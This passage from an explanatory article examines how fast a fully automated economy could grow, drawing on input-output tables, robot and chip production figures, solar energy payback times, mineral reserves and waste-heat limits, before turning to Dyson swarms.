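Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is the part that industries use up in making other goods, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment an economy needs to grow at rate g. Only one value of g, the Von Neumann growth rate, allows every output to be positive. The solution also gives the best size for each industry.

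To use the equation, an economist needs to know what every industry buys from every other. Governments publish this information in input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

### An estimate from American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated the rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American tables for 398 industries from 2017, the latest year available in such detail. He assumed that AI and robots could do every job but that no other technology would improve. Each row of the table adds a cost to the rows above it.

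| Growth rate a year | Present working hours | Emergency hours | No stops at all | Doubling time, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

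Under emergency hours, every plant runs day and night, as in wartime, but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Binder expects an automated economy to run somewhere between this schedule and nonstop operation. Tables for other rich countries gave similar results.

In Binder's estimate, robots and computing reduce growth only slightly because he assumes they are cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked almost continuously would replace about $260,000 of human labour a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. A server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, would replace about 130 workers if matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But nobody sells a robot that can do most manual jobs, and he estimates that current humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

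Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. The effect is larger than that suggests. By his own figures, at emergency hours the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 18. That is still a fairly small slowdown for such a large error in the cost estimate.

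The energy source matters about as much. The third row assumes that mining, including oil and gas, needs twice as much equipment as it does now. If industry ran entirely on electricity, the rate before construction delays would fall from 0.70 to 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. The solar and nuclear figures use projected costs for 2030. Binder accepts that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

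Construction delays cost more when growth is faster, because a half-built factory contributes nothing while the rest of the economy expands. If equipment could copy itself at rate a without delay, but each new unit waited L years before starting work, growth would satisfy

g = a × e^(−gL).

With a one-year delay, raising a from 0.8 to 8 raises growth from 0.49 to 1.6, so equipment ten times as productive would make growth only about three times as fast. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

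For the last row he used a standard economic model of saving, in which growth is

(g − ρ)/η.

ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The results fit values of about 0.1 for ρ and 1.5 for η.

Growing at 0.32 when the maximum is 0.59 means reinvesting more than half of net output, whereas people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If they kept consuming that share and growth fell in proportion, the rate would be about 0.12 and output would double roughly every six years. That would be faster than almost any country has grown for long, but well below the 30 per cent a year that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

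### Getting there from the present economy

All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery is 1.1 per cent of American output, but it would be 17 per cent of the fastest-growing economy. Metal production would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to almost 20 per cent.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculated the quickest way to move from one mix to the other without cutting consumption below its present level. He measured progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. Without construction delays, and with plants running emergency hours, energy output would double in 2.4 years. Realistic delays would increase this to about four years, but the next doubling would be much faster. If the economy saved half its output and new equipment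 took half a year to come into use, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3.

A simpler model shows why the process could start small. Suppose investors put a fraction s of national income each year into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after

t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

years, where k is the value of equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. The United States invests about 13 per cent of its income in physical capital. If all of that went to the automated sector, output would double in about five years. If only 0.1 per cent did, it would take about twelve. Cutting investment 130-fold adds only seven years because the sector soon depends mostly on its own output.

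Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save a few months at most. People use most of these buildings, and a house contains little that would help to build a factory.

If the world's energy output first doubled in 4.3 years and then doubled every 2.3 years, six doublings would take about 16 years. Output would then pass the threshold of 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, if energy and materials did not run short.

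But the 16 years start only when machines can do every job. The calculation also assumes a near-perfect planner who knows what growth is coming and sends every machine where it will be most useful. Real investors would wait for proof, build too much of some things and queue for others. Binder mentions an initial period of this kind but leaves it out of the calculation. He also notes that industry may already have shifted towards automation and machinery by then, which would shorten the transition.

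### Cheaper machines and older methods

American factories were designed for expensive workers and low interest rates, and an automated economy would have neither. In the third part of the series, Binder looked for production methods that would suit such an economy better, using only technology that exists or has existed. His central estimate is a Von Neumann growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

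He is most confident about the change that leaves out whatever industry provides only for people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll services. Combining this with the shortest construction delays that any builder has achieved gives a rate of 0.88, or a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine built to last 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly. If output doubled every year, the economy would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out, so a machine that cost less and lasted five years would be a better investment. Nobody has tested how much cheaper most equipment could be. Binder used limits that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated for each type of equipment, and he says no empirical figures support them.

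Older production methods could also speed up growth. Binder estimates that the free-labour growth rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947 because companies have replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may need less equipment per tonne than a modern mill with five, so it can be the better choice when robots are cheap. But Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with their earlier versions, some of them only by inflation-adjusted prices. The estimated doubling time of four to eight months also leaves out the higher cost of mining and the output that people would consume. It is much less certain than the estimate of about a year.

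### From human labour to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. The last would be far faster than anything in Binder's first three parts.

| Stage | Estimated speed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Output rises about tenfold, once | Gaps between average and best workers and firms |
| Robots run the factories | Robots double in about a year, then faster | Value of factory output, cost of robots, experience curves |
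| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | Growth of fruit fly and rat populations |

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and follow instructions from AI. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a twofold gain from better workers, threefold from better management and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. Multiplied together, these give a roughly tenfold gain.

That figure is probably too high for heavy industry. Producing ten times as much takes about ten times as much steel and power, which existing mills and power stations could not supply even with better instructions. Binder also found smaller differences between plants. In a typical industry, the best tenth of plants each produce at least 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thought AI could close only about a third of the underlying differences.

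The second stage has better support. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night and managing them better could shorten this, so Davidson and Hadshar settle on a year or less. A separate estimate, based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost, is similar. Binder's figure also agrees, but this is weak confirmation because he helped suggest the first method to Davidson and Hadshar.

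Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate from there because of experience curves, the tendency for a product's cost to fall as total production rises. If robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. In past data, hardware costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, and energy technology costs halved after 2 to 10. They think the robot growth rate would probably double after every 1 to 5 doublings in the number of robots.

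With three doublings as the middle case, the first three might take a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on. The total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years,

at which point the number of robots would be infinite. Some limit would have to stop the process earlier. The authors estimate that the Earth could power about 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times as many as the humanoids that manufacturers have made so far. Extending the middle case that far gives a doubling time of a few hours.

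This is the most speculative part of the argument. Experience curves come from products whose output grew much less than a billionfold, and in this calculation they apply only to robots. Robots make up just 1.4 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Even free robots would not make that economy grow much faster, because it would still need steel, buildings and power stations. The world has already made enormous amounts of these, so doubling the total ever made takes much longer than it does for a new product. Davidson and Hadshar say that one type of equipment with a worse experience curve could hold back all the rest. A reader of the online version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that AI might learn more from each unit than people do, which would make the curve steeper, but there is no data on this.

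For the final stage, Davidson and Hadshar point out that small things can copy themselves quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Flies and rats have brains, so fairly complex organisms can multiply at that speed. But animals eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't need to mine ore or build power stations. An industry of microscopic machines would have to do that work or make it unnecessary. It would also have to collect the energy to copy itself, and solar panels take months or years to collect as much energy as it takes to make them. The animal examples show that fast copying is physically possible, but not that engineers could build an industry that does it.

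### Robot production so far

Since 2001, the Japanese company FANUC has run an automated factory near Mount Fuji where robots assemble other robots day and night, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). This has not started an industrial explosion, because assembly is only one step in production. For the process to sustain itself, machines would also have to make the parts, the metal and the factories.

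For Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots the world makes.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

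The average doubling time is about three years. Humanoid robots are growing much faster, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing rather than useful work. The industrial arms that do most factory work are growing slowest.

Manufacturers could not make humanoids by the million without first expanding the supply of reducers, the precision gears that trade speed for force at each joint. Robots need them because electric motors spin fast with little force. One humanoid design uses six planetary reducers and four of another type. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million of the other type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids even if every other customer went without. That is 30 times the current output of humanoids, but tiny compared with the human workforce. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

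The limit is temporary, because making reducers does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière think production could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, while people still build and run the factories. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million. Binder's transition has about 20 million robots in use after four years, which would require production near the top of that range.

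Wartime production shows that manufacturers can expand very quickly. During the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Binder's rate of 0.59 is equivalent to only 1.8-fold. However, the aircraft industry was able to take over car factories and draw steel, power and workers from the rest of the economy, whereas an economy expanding every heavy industry at once has nowhere else to get them.

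Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The Chinese figure fits Binder's assumptions about delays, but the Western figure is much longer than the three to six months he thinks robot builders could achieve.

### Chip factories

Robots need chips as well as gears, and chips are harder to make. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers what would happen if AI did all the engineering work and trained human technicians quickly, but nobody had humanoid robots. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, would still be a bottleneck. It makes about 65 of these machines a year, customers wait 12 to 18 months for one, and its specialised suppliers would have to expand too.

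How much this matters depends on how much computation a robot needs. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 20 million robots working day and night would need about 5 million of the AI chips that Binder priced. Current production could probably supply that many, although other users would want the same chips. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each, which is still within the range of Carlsmith's main estimate for the brain, the robots would need 500 million chips. A chip shortage could then delay the robots that might otherwise have helped build chip factories.

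Binder doubts that chips would be the main bottleneck. Replying to readers as djbinder, he argued that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long waits. But he also wrote that he had not investigated the question in detail, and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector of his model. Such a bottleneck is easy to miss in national accounts. If ASML took five years to double its output, the average for all machinery would hardly change, but the most advanced chips would still be scarce.

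### Work that machines cannot do

Binder's calculation assumes full automation, and he gives two reasons to think AI that can do all office work would lead to it. Engineers and animators already need spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move, so an AI that could replace them should be able to control a robot. Simple machines can also do skilled work when they are controlled well, as people have shown since the late 1940s by handling radioactive material with remote-controlled arms.

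The second reason is stronger than the first. A remote-controlled arm shows that a human brain can manage with poor hands, but present AI is much better at writing software than at handling objects. Binder says current robots may lack dexterity and intelligence. He expects advanced AI to solve both problems, which is plausible but unproven.

Full automation may not be necessary at first. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This relies on the economic models' optimistic assumption that everything moves to the remaining tasks. Even if that held, a 20-fold increase in energy use would reach only a third of the 1 per cent threshold. Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

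### Who would buy the output

An economy that doubled every year would soon make far more than people could use. Nobody wants a new car every few days, so it may seem that growth would have to stop for lack of customers.

An industrial explosion would produce few consumer goods. Most of its output would be machinery, metal and buildings, which companies would buy to expand. People also want much more than they have. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But that is only three or four doublings, and companies build factories because they expect to sell something in the end, so consumer demand alone might not sustain six doublings.

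Beyond that point, the argument depends on competition. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years. More output means more weapons, so neither country can safely consume its gains while the other reinvests. Binder argues that regulation would likewise be unstable, because if one country banned automated industry, another could gain enormously by allowing it.

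Competition is a good reason to expect some governments to keep investing after their citizens have enough, but a weaker reason to think nobody could stop them. Governments that fear an industrial arms race also have a reason to limit it together, and an agreement is easier to enforce when a vital input comes from very few suppliers. If automated industry still depended on ASML's machines, a handful of governments could restrict it, though their control would weaken as other companies learned to make the same equipment.

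Grilo (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. History supports Grilo's point. Binder estimates that the free-labour growth rate of American industry was more than twice as high in 1947 as it is now. But the economy never grew at anything like that rate, because factories needed workers.

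Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen. That is mostly fair, since even his slower estimates are far above 2 per cent a year. But whether output doubles every year or every six years depends largely on how much people choose to reinvest, which input-output tables cannot predict.

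## What the Earth's energy, minerals and climate allow

Even if investors reinvested everything in new factories, an automated industry would need energy and metal to build its power stations. The energy needed to build a solar farm limits how fast solar farms can multiply, even on a much larger planet. Land, minerals and the climate limit how big the industry can become, even if it grows slowly.

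### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce the energy needed to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 million joules to make and produces 10 million joules a day pays back in ten days. If all the energy from a fleet of such panels goes into making more of them, the fleet can grow by at most a tenth of its size per day. In general,

g ≤ 1/T,

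where g is the growth rate and T is the payback time. The doubling time is therefore at least 0.69 times T, or seven days in this example. If half the energy goes to other uses, the minimum is 14 days. Free labour does not remove this limit, because robots and factories need energy too.

Binder calculated a payback time for each American industry in his tables, which is the time its equipment takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself. He assumed that robots did all the work and that plants ran day and night. The payback time is about 41 days for oil and gas extraction, 30 for electricity, and 18 for iron and steel. But if the economy ran entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the payback time for electricity would be about 1.6 years. Electricity supply could then double in 13 months at best, and the whole economy in about 17. Solar takes longer because manufacturers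 use nearly all the energy up front, to make equipment meant to last 25 years.

### A solar farm designed to copy itself

In June 2026 Binder estimated how short the payback time could become with better technology. He chose solar power because wind and hydropower are too limited and large nuclear plants take a long time to build. Known fossil fuel reserves contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon, which could supply power equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, but only for roughly a year. Burning them all would also warm the planet by more than one and a half degrees.

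Better metalworking would help only a little, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum energy physics allows. Using less material would save far more. If the number of panels doubles every few weeks, each panel needs to last only about a year, so it can do without heavy glass and frames.

Binder's design is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out over the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. Each square metre takes 4.1 million joules to make. At a sunny site it would produce an average of 40 watts over day and night, or 3.5 million joules a day. It would therefore take about 1.2 days to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

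Cables, converters, batteries and power lines take more energy than the film. The table shows the payback time of the complete system.

| Length of power line | Without storage | With storage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

Storage shortens the payback time over long distances because it evens out the flow of power. Without storage, the line has to carry the midday peak and needs about two and a half times as much metal. Binder chose iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy, but the ore costs almost nothing.

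These payback times leave out the factories. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 trillion joules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 trillion. The cell needs 16 days to make aluminium worth as much energy as the cell itself. That hardly matters in a slow economy, which spreads the cost of the cell over years of output. If the economy doubled every two weeks, most cells would be too new to have produced much. For the system with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line, including the factories gives a payback time in days of

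T = 10.4 + 154g,

where g is the growth rate per day. Combining this with g = 1/T gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The time it takes to process materials and build factories raises this to 16 days. Binder also tried adding up to 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain. Across the designs he tested, the shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

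### What the design assumes

Several parts of this system do not exist at the necessary scale, or at all:

- Perovskite film that survives a year outdoors. Small laboratory cells of this kind have reached 28 per cent efficiency, and the design needs about 25 per cent from panels made in bulk.
- A battery catalyst that lasts a year. Researchers have shown that it works for hundreds of hours, and a year has 8,760.
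- Robots that can mine, manufacture and install everything around the clock, with very little waiting between steps.
- Factories that robots can build in two to five weeks. Binder used Claude to estimate these times and the lightest workable factory for each process.

The result does not depend heavily on the assumption that factories are light. If they needed as much equipment as present-day industry uses, the doubling time before delays would be 32 days instead of 13. It would lengthen more if the film failed, because ordinary silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. The assumption about robots matters most, since human crews could not build smelters in a few weeks.

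If all these technologies worked, energy would not have to limit growth to one doubling a year, but other industries still might. In Binder's tables for present technology, making all energy free would shorten the economy's doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Robots, vehicles and chips have long supply chains, and he found their limits much harder to work out from basic physics. So no comparable estimate shows that a whole industrial economy could double in weeks.

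### Minerals

Binder also calculated how much of each scarce element his system would need, assuming it includes storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines. Amounts in the table are in millions of tonnes, and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, and the threshold for transforming a planet's resources is about 1,200. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows how much power the system could supply before it used up known reserves.

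| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | – | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | – | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |
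| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | over 2,000 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | over 260,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | above 6,000 TW |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | over 7,500,000 | above 6,000 TW |

Reserves are deposits that companies have measured and could mine at a profit today. Resources also include deposits that are too poor, too deep or too uncertain to count as reserves. Higher prices and better mining methods turn resources into reserves, so running out of reserves does not mean running out of the element. Iodine, for example, could be extracted from seawater, though at a higher cost. Caesium is harder to get from other sources, but only the perovskite layers need it, and Binder thinks designs without it should be possible. In an interview for Forethought, he argued that scarce raw materials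 are not a hard barrier to growth.

He is too optimistic about copper. He writes that it would run short only after panels covered most of the Earth's land, which he equates with 6,000 terawatts. But by his own figures, reserves would run out at 1,100 terawatts and identified resources at 1,700. He may be counting undiscovered deposits, which the US Geological Survey has put at about 3.5 billion tonnes.

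Manufacturers can also switch materials. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) compares the use of 18 commodities since about 1960. Aluminium use grew by 4.6 per cent a year, but tin and lead use by only about 1 per cent. Output per unit of land rose by almost 4 per cent a year. Abbot and Malani take these trends as evidence that the economy can shift away from whatever is scarce. However, the use of all 18 commodities increased, and copper use grew faster than energy use. The data show that substitution can slow the growth in demand for a material over decades, but an industry that doubles every year would need a stronger effect.

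Miners could also get more metal from poorer ore. They now process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. If the ore were ten times poorer, they would process 2,000 tonnes and use up to ten times as much energy. But copper accounts for less than 4 per cent of the energy in Binder's system, so the system's payback time would rise from about 10 days to 14. Mining poorer ore would slow growth slightly but do far more damage to the land.

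In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy warns against relying on past experience here, because miners take the easiest deposits first. Growth in mining also has to stop eventually, even with good substitutes. Recycling would then become essential. A system that lasts one year needs replacing every year, so the figures in the table would become annual requirements unless recycling recovered nearly all of the metal.

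### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. This has little effect on the global climate today, but it matters more where people concentrate their energy use. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites a forecast that heat from cities could warm whole continental regions by 0.4 to 0.9 degrees by 2100.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the global effect from the balance between incoming and outgoing energy:

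S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

On the left, S is the strength of sunlight, A is the share the Earth reflects, and Q is the heat people add per square metre. On the right is the heat that escapes to space. It depends on the surface temperature T in kelvin, a physical constant σ, and τ, which represents the greenhouse effect. Because escaping heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, 1 per cent more heat requires a temperature increase of only about a quarter of 1 per cent:

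ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (added heat / absorbed sunlight).

Adding heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, about 1,200 terawatts, would warm the Earth by 0.6 to 0.7 degrees before feedbacks. This warming is a quarter of 1 per cent of the Earth's temperature, which gives 0.7 degrees using the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, or 0.6 using 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space.

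Feedbacks would increase this warming, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by 3 degrees. If the climate responded the same way to waste heat, the 2.4 watts per square metre at the threshold would cause about 1.8 degrees of warming. When Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on the United States and western Europe, it also gave less warming than detailed climate simulations, 0.36 degrees compared with 0.44 to 0.54.

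At higher power, waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable. Balbi and Lingam cite evidence that a rapid warming of 6 degrees might collapse global biodiversity. By their formula, that much warming would take about 10,000 terawatts. The most dangerous limit is a runaway greenhouse, in which warming and evaporation reinforce each other until the oceans boil away. Abbot and Malani report that in climate models this begins at 10 to 21 per cent more sunlight than now, equivalent to 12,000 to 25,000 terawatts of added heat. An industry at the 1 per cent threshold would reach at most a tenth of that level.

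Balbi and Lingam also give a ceiling of 0.85 to 0.9 on Sagan's scale for any civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet. This would rule out the 1 per cent threshold, which is at 0.91. But by their warming formula, a civilisation at 0.9 would warm its planet by only about half a degree. The ceiling is supposed to equal the planet's surface area multiplied by the gap between the strongest and weakest sunlight that allow liquid water. That gap is at least 900 watts per square metre, which gives a ceiling of about 1.2. Entering the gap as a multiple of present sunlight, instead of in watts per square metre, reproduces the published range, so they probably made a mistake in the units.

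### Why the colour of the ground matters

All the energy released by fusion or fission adds extra heat to the planet. A plant that turns 40 per cent of that energy into electricity adds 2.5 watts of heat for every watt it supplies, because the electricity also becomes heat when customers use it.

Solar panels use sunlight that was arriving anyway, so they add heat only if they reflect less of it than the ground they cover. For each watt of electricity, the extra heat is

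(share the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) / efficiency.

The table assumes that panels reflect 10 per cent of sunlight and turn 20 per cent into electricity. It uses typical values for the ground and leaves out sunlight absorbed by the air on its way back to space.

| Surface under the panels | Sunlight it reflects | Extra heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Desert sand | 40% | 1.5 watts |
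| Grassland | 20% | 0.5 watts |
| Forest | 12% | 0.1 watts |
| Open sea | 6% | −0.2 watts |
| Fusion or fission plant, for comparison | – | 2.5 watts |

Balbi and Lingam estimate that solar power could add as little as 0.3 watts of heat per watt generated, but they assume perfectly efficient panels. With realistic panels, solar power's advantage over nuclear power is much smaller in deserts, where panels would do the least harm to farms and wildlife. Supplying 1,200 terawatts of electricity from panels on sand would warm the planet by about 1 degree before climate feedbacks. Panels would add less heat if they were more efficient or reflected the wavelengths they could not use.

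People could offset some of the heat by making the Earth reflect more sunlight. At the 1 per cent threshold, raising the reflected share from 30 to 30.7 per cent would be enough. Reflective particles in the atmosphere or shades in space might do this, though shades would also reduce the light available to solar panels. Abbot and Malani point out that even blocking all sunlight would only slightly delay the point at which exponentially growing waste heat overheated the planet. Balbi and Lingam's more lasting solution is to move energy-intensive industry into space.

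### How soon heat would stop growth

Murphy calculated that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He used this to show that it is absurd to extend past growth indefinitely, and he expects energy use to peak long before then, possibly within decades.

Abbot and Malani replied that growth in the economy need not mean equal growth in energy use. From 1965 to 2020, income per person grew by 1.73 per cent a year, population by 1.54 per cent, and output per unit of energy by 1.2 per cent. Energy use therefore grew by

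1.73 + 1.54 − 1.2 = 2.07 per cent a year.

If the population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would grow by only 0.53 per cent a year, and dangerous heating would be more than a thousand years away. In a more detailed model, the date depends heavily on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the exponent for this is raised from 0.9 to 1.1, dangerous heating goes from never happening to happening in less than 200 years.

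Efficiency cannot improve forever, however. Murphy notes that electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion, and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He also doubts that the economy could keep growing after its use of physical resources stopped growing. If those resources started as half of the economy, and the economy then grew tenfold each century without using more of them, their share would fall to 5 per cent after one century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food and energy would be so cheap that one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. But Abbot and Malani think people could keep shifting their spending towards goods and services that use fewer resources.

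This debate concerns an economy that depends on human workers. A stable population would not slow growth in energy use if companies could manufacture robots to do the work, and a 1.2 per cent annual gain in efficiency would make little difference to an economy growing by 30 per cent or more. Energy use would reach Murphy's boiling point after just under 14 doublings, or in about 14 years if industry doubled every year. If the first doubling took 4.3 years and each later one took 2.3, as in one of Binder's estimates, it would take about 34 years. Waste heat would then be a problem for people alive today, and governments would have to limit energy use on Earth within a few decades.

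### Land, ecosystems and people

The table, calculated from Binder's figures, shows what his solar design would require at different power levels. After losses in storage and transmission, each square metre of film would deliver about 26 watts instead of 40. Covering all the Earth's land would therefore supply about 4,000 terawatts, not 6,000, even if every place were as sunny as a good solar site.

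| Power | Area of film | Share of land | Iron (tonnes) | Rock mined for copper (tonnes) | Plastic (tonnes) | Warming from that much added heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 TW | 0.7 million km² | 0.5% | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.05 billion | 0.01° |
| 100 TW | 3.8 million km² | 2.5% | 2.8 billion | 18 billion | 0.26 billion | 0.05° |
| 1,200 TW | 45 million km² | 30% | 33 billion | 210 billion | 3.1 billion | 0.6° |
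| 4,000 TW | 149 million km² | 100% | 110 billion | 700 billion | 10 billion | 2° |

At 100 terawatts, five times present energy use, the film would cover less than half the area of the Sahara. At 1,200 terawatts, it would cover an area the size of Asia. The world has only about 28 million square kilometres of barren land without permanent ice, so another 17 million, slightly more than all present cropland, would have to come from farmland, grassland, forest or the sea. The system would contain as much copper as mines produce in about 45 years. Unless factories could recycle the old film, replacing it every year would take about seven times the world's present output of plastic.

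Plants cannot grow under plastic film laid on the ground, so any ecosystem it covered would die. Nuclear power would spare most of this land but would add more heat. Floating panels could also spare it, but they would block light that life in the water below needs.

People could in principle survive the loss of much of their farmland. Each person needs about 100 watts of food energy, which comes to about 0.8 terawatts for everyone. If factories could make food from electricity at 10 per cent efficiency, feeding the world would take 8 terawatts, less than 1 per cent of the power at the threshold. No country feeds its population this way, and the owners of the power supply would have to choose to use some of it for food. People who lived on the land would also have to move.

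They might have little warning, because going from 100 to 1,200 terawatts takes only about three and a half doublings. If industry doubled every year, it would grow from covering less than half of the Sahara to an area the size of Asia in under four years.

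## Expansion into the solar system

In space, industry could grow without covering farmland or heating the Earth, and it would have far more sunlight. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors to capture most of the star's energy. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate collectors, each in its own orbit around the Sun. Dyson thought the solid shell that people often picture was mechanically impossible.

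A complete swarm that turned a third of the sunlight into useful power would supply 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, about six trillion times what humanity uses. A tiny part of one would reach the 1 per cent threshold for transforming a planet's resources. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so 400,000 square kilometres of collectors, roughly the area of California, would supply 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts at the same efficiency. Industry would have to use most of this power in space to avoid heating the Earth.

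Collectors in a complete swarm could collide, because covering the Sun in every direction takes orbits at many different angles. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains that only a limited number of belts fit without crossing. The astronomer Brian Lacki found in *Ground to Dust* (2025) that collisions would eventually grind down an unmaintained swarm. Steering the collectors would prevent this, but it usually takes propellant, and using it would slowly reduce the swarm's mass. These losses matter over millions of years, so they are a weak objection to building a swarm.

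### Dismantling Mercury

The best-known timetable for a swarm is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars could easily reach other galaxies too. The title refers to how long a swarm would take to collect enough energy to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. They describe the work as exploratory engineering, which asks what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. The timetable starts once people have self-copying machines and capable AI, which they assume will happen within the next few millennia.

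They chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as large as its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, or a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. The collectors would be light mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. The process has five steps:

1. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
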